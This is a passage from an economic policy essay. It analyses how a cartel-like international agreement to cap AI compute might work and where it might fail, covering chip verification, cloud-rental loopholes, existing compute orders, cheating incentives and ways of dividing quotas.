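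AI resembles these cases in that a few large companies dominate the industry, which helps a cartel, and entry at the frontier is expensive. Japanese export cartels, which had active state support, lasted 10 years on average, the longest in the larger samples. They are probably a better guide to a lawful agreement than secret cartels. But a long life doesn't show that a cartel restrained anyone, because some continued on paper with little effect on prices.

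Rapid growth is the main reason to expect an AI agreement to do worse. One British study that Levenstein and Suslow cite found that firms were most likely to collude in markets with moderate growth. Fast growth made future profits more valuable, but it also created uncertainty and attracted newcomers. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Even at the more recent rate of 2.6-fold, it would grow more than a hundredfold in five years. A cement cartel could go that long with few changes to its terms, but an AI agreement would probably need new terms every few months, and each negotiation could fail.

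Many older cartels limited prices or sales but not investment. When the German coal and Norwegian cement cartels raised prices, their members built more capacity. An AI capacity agreement would limit construction directly, as some European steel cartels did. That would make a later glut less likely, but it would also leave members little spare capacity to fight a newcomer.

### Counting the chips

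Outsiders can see a large data center, but they can't easily tell how much computing it does. Cottier and Bye estimated the Horinger site's power supply from the number, size and type of cooling units in satellite images, and estimated which Huawei chips were inside from when the buildings opened and which chips were on sale then. They excluded one zone because it had so few cooling towers. Blurred fan blades and what looked like water vapor suggested that other buildings were running. Their 90% range for the site's computing power still runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, which is wide enough that a company could hide a large breach within it.

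The very large sites that Liang describes account for only about 27% of the world's AI compute, so satellites alone would miss most of it. Inspectors would also need delivery records and access to buildings. Counting chips as they leave the factory would be easier than searching for them later, since nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. But inspectors could still lose track of chips after that. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz considers this gap consistent with smuggling (*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*).

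Renting creates another loophole. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a system's location doesn't determine who uses it, because many systems are available through the cloud. If inspectors counted only the chips a company owned, a lab could rent more from a company in another country that hadn't signed. Counting only the chips a company used would let a large cloud provider keep building for customers who hadn't signed. A better rule would count each chip toward the limit of the company using it if that company had signed, and otherwise toward the owner's. Cloud providers would then have to know who their customers were. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States needs a similar requirement to enforce its existing export controls.

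Companies could also get more work out of the compute they were allowed. The world's capacity to run AI agents has recently grown by a factor of 4.6 a year, while its total compute has grown by a factor of 2.6, so each unit of compute could run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year before. If signatories made the same improvement by replacing their chips, without raising their rated computing power, 40 units would do the work of about 71 old ones, more than the 64 the firms would have built under competition. Better software would have a similar effect and would be harder for inspectors to measure. Regulators could lower the limit as efficiency improved, but companies would then gain less from improving efficiency and would have a reason to hide their improvements.

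### Orders the companies have already placed

An agreement that allowed companies to complete their existing orders might do very little for years. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments outside that total. If each firm in the example had already ordered 14 units, an agreement that exempted those orders would allow a total of 56 and achieve only a third of the intended cut from 64 to 40.

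If the agreement didn't allow for those orders, firms would be much more tempted to cheat. Suppose a firm has ordered 25 units and must pay 20 for each, whether it uses them or not. If it kept to its limit of 10, it would receive 600 from customers and pay 500 to suppliers, for a profit of 100. If it used all 25 while the other firms kept to their limits, its profit would be 625. Cheating would therefore add 525 to its profit, compared with 225 without the orders. The firm could reduce this gain from cheating by canceling orders or reselling the equipment, but a buyer outside the agreement would use the chips.

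A limit would affect companies differently depending on its terms. Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which it blamed mainly on compute rented under short-term contracts. It plans to replace these rentals with cheaper long-term capacity. A cap on each company's total compute would still allow that, because Anthropic could let a rental expire whenever new capacity opened. A freeze on construction might leave it paying the higher rates for years.

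Companies would also have a reason to order more while they negotiated, particularly if they expected existing orders to be exempt. The negotiators could prevent this by exempting only orders placed before the talks began. That would favor companies that had bought early, and those that had waited would probably demand something in return.

### Dividing the quota

Any way of dividing a limit favors some companies over others. Proportional growth would favor the leading labs, as the earlier comparison showed, and companies could manipulate most of the other obvious rules.

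| Basis for the quota | Who would gain most | How a company could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute it owns | Hyperscalers | Buy chips just before the count |
| Compute it uses | The largest labs, even if they rent | Rent extra capacity before the count |
| Existing orders | Companies with large contracts, such as Anthropic | Sign contracts that it can later cancel |
| Equal shares | Small labs and newcomers | Divide itself into several companies |
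| AI revenue | Labs with many paying customers | Count other sales as AI revenue |
| Auction | Companies with the most money | Buy quota to keep it from rivals |
| Safety record | Labs that do well on the chosen tests | Train models to pass those tests |

How the quotas are divided also affects whether the agreement holds. With a total of 40 units, the price is 60 and a firm earns 40 on each unit. A firm with a quota below 6.4 would refuse to sign, because it would earn less than the 256 it gets under competition. A firm with a quota of 8 would sign, but it would have more to gain from cheating than a firm with a quota of 12. It would comply only if its d were at least 0.80, while the firm with 12 would need only 0.47. With equal quotas, every firm would need a d of at least 0.61. The firm with the smallest quota is therefore the most likely to cheat, and in AI that could easily be a lab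 that is growing fast from a low base.

Trading quotas could reduce the problem. A lab that needed more compute could rent another member's unused quota, much as citric acid makers bought from members that had sold too little. The total would stay the same, and members wouldn't have to renegotiate every time one of them grew faster than expected. A large company could still refuse to rent to a competitor it saw as a threat, which is another reason for a public body to reserve some quota for smaller labs.
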